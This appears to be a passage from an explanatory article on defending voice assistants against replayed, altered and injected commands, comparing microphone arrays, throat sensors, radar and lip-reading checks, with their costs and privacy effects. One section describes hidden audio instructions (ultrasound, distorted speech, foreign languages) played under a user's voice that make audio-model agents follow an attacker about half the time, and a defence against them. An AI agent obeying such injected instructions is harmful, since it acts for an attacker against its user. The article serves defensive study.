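The ring shape keeps this measure stable when the speaker moves. In a simulation with six microphones, the spread of their distances from the speaker hardly changed between one and three metres, whatever the angle, but with two microphones it varied widely.

Meng and colleagues tested ArrayID on 20 people and 14 playback devices. It wrongly accepted 13 of 22,539 replayed commands and rejected 40 of 10,241 genuine ones, a false alarm rate of 0.39 per cent. That is less than half of C-MIND's rate, and ArrayID doesn't require the user to wear a device.

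These figures come from people whose voices were also in the training data. Overall accuracy fell to 93 per cent for new users, and to 75 per cent for the worst-affected person. A user can avoid most of this loss by recording about 50 commands, which takes less than three minutes. Background noise is harder to fix. Accuracy fell from 98.8 per cent with noise at 45 decibels to 86.3 per cent at 65 decibels. The work seems to date from about 2021, so the results may not hold for newer loudspeakers.

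ArrayID caught all 100 of the disguised voice commands that Meng and colleagues tried. It detected that they came from a loudspeaker, not that anything was wrong with the words. If software adds adversarial noise to a person's speech after the microphones have recorded it, the differences between the microphones' recordings still look like those of a live speaker.

### Two voices at once

Some newer assistants are agents, programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks such as sending messages or changing settings. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on 11 audio models that can serve as agents. The attacks played hidden instructions while the user was speaking, including ultrasound, distorted speech and foreign languages. The models followed the attacker's instruction 49 per cent of the time, averaged over ten kinds of attack.

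Their defence, CADV, separates the recording into a main voice and a fainter one. It blocks the input if three conditions hold:

- the fainter track is loud enough to matter
- its voice differs from the main voice
- a speech recogniser finds meaningful words in it

The user doesn't need to record their voice in advance. With CADV, the average attack success rate fell from 49 to 14 per cent, though one kind of ultrasound attack still worked 34 per cent of the time.

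CADV's false alarm rate depends on who else is talking. Liu and colleagues mixed genuine commands with recorded background noise, 200 for each place. CADV wrongly flagged at most 1.5 per cent in a station, in street traffic, on a bus and in a park, but 14 per cent in a cafeteria and 35 per cent in a meeting. A camera could help in a meeting by showing which person is giving the command. It could also help when the hidden voice is a clone of the user's, which CADV may fail to distinguish from the real voice. The lip check would have to compare words or timing closely, because the user's mouth is moving during the attack.

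### A live speaker and a correct transcript

The next table applies each check to the four attacks on the woman who says "play some music". It assumes that she is within range of the sensors and that the attacker can't alter their data. The entries are based mostly on how the checks work, because no study has tested all the checks on the same attacks.

| Check | Perturbed speech | Replaced track | Outside voice | Joint forgery |
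|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-recording test | Some attacks | No | No | No |
| Wearable sensor | Unlikely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Throat radar | Unlikely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microphone array | No | Uncertain | Loudspeakers only | Uncertain |
| Speaker comparison | No | No | Only while she is talking | No |
| Lip-reading transcript | If the words look different | If the words look different | Yes | Only if the forgery is poor |

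Wearables and radar have an advantage over cameras when an attacker forges both the audio and the video. Retalking software can make the lips in a video fit any sound, but it can't make the real speaker's throat vibrate to match. Sensors that compare vibration with sound are less useful when an attacker adds faint noise to someone's real speech, because the speaker's vibrations still closely match the altered audio.

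A second transcript could also come from a source other than a camera. VAuth's sensor can record most of the frequencies in speech, so a device could transcribe the vibration and compare that text with the microphone's. If an attacker had altered only the microphone's signal, the two transcripts would differ. The accuracy of this approach is unknown because Feng and colleagues compared signals, not transcripts. A second microphone with its own connection might provide the second transcript more cheaply.

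A throat vibration sensor could also help distinguish sounds that look alike on the lips. The vocal cords start vibrating earlier for b than for p, so the sensor might distinguish "b four" from "p four". It would help less with b and m, because the vocal cords vibrate through much of both sounds.

### Where a camera already faces the user

On a video call, the recipient can check the caller's lips without asking them to buy or wear anything. A wearable or radar would help only if the caller had one and the recipient could trust its data. But someone who can forge the caller's voice can often forge the video too, so a lip check works best against attackers who control only the sound.

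A camera could work well in a car because the driver sits in a known place, and some cars already have a camera pointing there. Road noise would make a microphone array less reliable, and a driver's watch is probably too far from their mouth when their hands are on the wheel. The camera could also help the car ignore commands from the radio or the back seat. Darkness and turned heads would still cause false alarms.

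A robot can turn towards the person talking to it and get the frontal view that lip reading needs. It may also hear several people talking at once, as in the meeting where speaker comparison did badly. But the robot's movement may blur the picture, and none of these studies tested a moving camera.

At home, the best choice depends on the device. A smart speaker without a camera can use its microphone array, which Meng and colleagues tested at distances of up to 2.4 metres. A smart display with a camera can also check lip movement. Google's Look and Talk feature on the Nest Hub Max uses lip movement to help decide whether to accept speech, though Google built it for convenience, not to defend against forged commands.

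### Delay, computing and privacy

The half-recording test increases transcription work by about half. VAuth added 300 milliseconds on average, and ArrayID took 120 to 380 milliseconds on a desktop computer. VoxAnchor's networks took only 10 milliseconds, but they ran on a powerful graphics card, and this figure excludes the earlier processing of the radar signal. VAuth and ArrayID might feel slow in everyday use by the standard Google's engineers set for Look and Talk.

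A lip check that only verifies who is speaking needs a few video frames, whereas one that transcribes lip movement needs a larger model and video of the whole command. A device could reduce computation by recording the video but running the lip reader only when the audio transcript contains a risky request.

Cameras raise the most obvious privacy concerns because they record the room and anyone else in it. A device that can read lips could recover some of what people say even with the microphone switched off, although today's models are bad at reading ordinary conversation. The other sensors can be intrusive too. VAuth's prototype sends the vibration and the sound to a server. Han and colleagues cite earlier work that used radar to detect spoken words through walls, though their system's short range limits what it can pick up from other people.

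Verification methods also differ in the data they store. A user who loses a VAuth sensor can pair a new one, but can't replace a stolen voiceprint. A lip check doesn't need a stored record of the user's face if it only compares the mouth with the sound or the transcript. The device can process the video itself and delete it after accepting or refusing the command.
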